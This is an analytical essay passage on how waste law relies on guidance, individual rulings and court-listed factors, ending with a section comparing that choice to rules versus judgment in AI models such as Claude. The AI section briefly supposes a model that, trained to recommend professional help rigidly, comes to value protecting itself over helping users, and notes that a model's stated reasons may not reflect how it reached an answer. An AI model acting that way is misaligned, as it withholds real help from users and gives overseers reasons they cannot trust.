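### Guidance, rulings and factors

Besides the verb "discard" and numerical limits, officials and companies rely on guidance, rulings about single materials and the factors that courts provide.

In 2003 the European Commission invited anyone with a better definition of waste to propose it. Most of those who commented preferred to keep the basic definition and clarify particular points. The Commission's guidance on by-products followed in 2007. The Commission thought that "in general it is clear what is or is not waste", and concentrated on production residues, where it was often unclear.

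Under the Commission's guidance, an official first asks whether the manufacturer chose to make the material. If so, it is a product. Altering the process to give the material particular technical characteristics suggests that the manufacturer did choose to make it. Otherwise the official treats the material as a residue and asks about its further use and processing. If it leaves the factory for further treatment, this may be evidence that the treatment is not part of the same production process. The Commission did not want officials to treat this evidence as conclusive, because specialised industries often send such work elsewhere.

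When Carnwath decided the OSS case in England in 2007, he urged the environment ministry and the Agency to agree on guidance. They published a draft in January 2010 and a final version, written jointly with the Welsh and Northern Irish authorities, in August 2012. Defra's *Guidance on the legal definition of waste and its application* (2012) has a practical part for businesses on whether a thing has become waste and, if so, when it stops being waste, and a longer part explaining the case law to specialists.

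Defra considers most decisions straightforward, and its guidance aims to help with the difficult ones, such as those about materials that have some value. Defra warns that the guidance does not change the definition or override the case law, so a company that follows the guidance may still lose in court. The authorities can correct guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute, but they can also change it after a company has built its plant.

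A ruling on a single material gives the holder more security, because an authority that has declared the material not to be waste would find it hard to accuse the holder of wrongly treating it as a product. But Porr Bau waited more than two years for an unfavourable ruling, and the Estonian water company could not get an individual assessment of its sludge at all. A ruling also covers only the circumstances in which the authority made it. If the farmers withdrew their orders, a favourable ruling on Porr Bau's soil would no longer be much evidence that the soil was not waste.

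Courts often list relevant factors and leave the decision to another body. The Court of Justice leaves it to the national court, and both expect environmental authorities to make most everyday decisions. This keeps decisions close to the people who can inspect the material, but it also lets each body avoid deciding the hardest part of the question. In the OSS case, for example, neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal determined how clean the oil was.

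### Judgment or slow rule-making?

These arrangements may be more a slow way of making rules than an alternative to them. With by-products, for example, the Court of Justice decided a case about one heap of granite in 2002 and applied similar tests to mines, refineries and pig farms over the next three years. The Commission issued guidance based on the tests in 2007, and legislators made them conditions in the directive in 2008. According to Defra, the member states asked for those conditions during the negotiations to codify the existing case law.

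The change took less time for contaminated soil, which the Court ruled on in 2004 and legislators excluded in 2008. The regulation that replaced the *Niselli* ruling on steel scrap came seven years later. In each of these examples, judges dealt with the material first, and legislators wrote a rule once they had seen what was at stake.

But the new rules still required judgment. Defra told officials to apply the conditions for by-products case by case, in light of all the circumstances. The directive allowed the EU to adopt detailed criteria for particular by-products, but by August 2012 the Commission had not proposed any.

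Case-by-case judgment seems to be more than a slow way of making rules, because the hard questions about some materials have not run out. They largely have for clean scrap metal, since one load of shredded steel is much like another and steelworks agree on what makes it usable. But sewage sludge, which Lord Reed had to consider in Scotland before 2007, was back before the Court of Justice in 2019 and 2020. Sludge varies with whatever enters the sewer, and people want to burn it in one place and spread it on land in another, so a decision about one plant gives limited help with the next.

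The argument for case-by-case judgment is therefore sound for fewer cases than its conclusion covers. It is most convincing when a material varies a lot or its effects depend on local conditions, and when legislators have not resolved the conflict between their aims. For uniform materials, judges' decisions mostly provide the experience needed to draft a rule later.

### Judgment in AI models

AI developers face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave. Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The company replaced it in January 2026 because, according to *Claude's new constitution*, it wanted the model to understand the reasons behind its instructions and apply them in new situations.

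In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, while accepting that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. They therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions.

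They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule rigidly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might come to value protecting itself over helping people.

Waste law supports their point about incentives only in part. A rule based on price would be easier to exploit than the judgment of an inspector, who can ask whether a one-euro sale is genuine. A rule is hard to manipulate only if the facts it depends on are hard to fake. A flat prohibition should therefore protect a model better than a rule with an exception for professionals, because anyone can claim to be a professional.

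Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that models could borrow legal methods of interpretation. A model could compare a new request with earlier decisions, follow the principles courts use to read statutes, or consider the purpose of an instruction. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant for the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The assistant must work out whether the user is going to the race or would prefer a cheaper room in Indianapolis. Boeglin thinks the law's methods for interpreting people's words could help the assistant weigh the instruction against past bookings and ordinary commercial practice.

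Such methods give a model an orderly way to reason, but they do not guarantee one answer. In 1987, Judges Starr and Mikva both applied them to the word "discarded" and reached opposite conclusions. This disagreement is tolerable in law because courts publish their reasons and higher courts can overturn them, as the Court of Appeal did with Burton's view of recovered fuel. But a model may make a similar judgment in a conversation that nobody else sees.

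Kolt and colleagues value the legal duty to give reasons because it lets people oversee decision-makers, but they acknowledge that current methods of explaining a model's outputs are often unreliable. They propose requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications. This would help people challenge a decision, but the system may have reached its answer in some other way. The same doubt applies to judges, as Carnwath implied when he wrote that the Court of Justice paid only lip service to "discard".

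Developers can investigate that doubt in a way courts cannot. They can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing one fact to see whether it affects the answer, whatever reasons the model gives. But this does not replace an appeal. Porr Bau could take the district authority's decision to an independent court, whereas someone who thinks a model has judged wrongly can usually complain only to the company that provides it.
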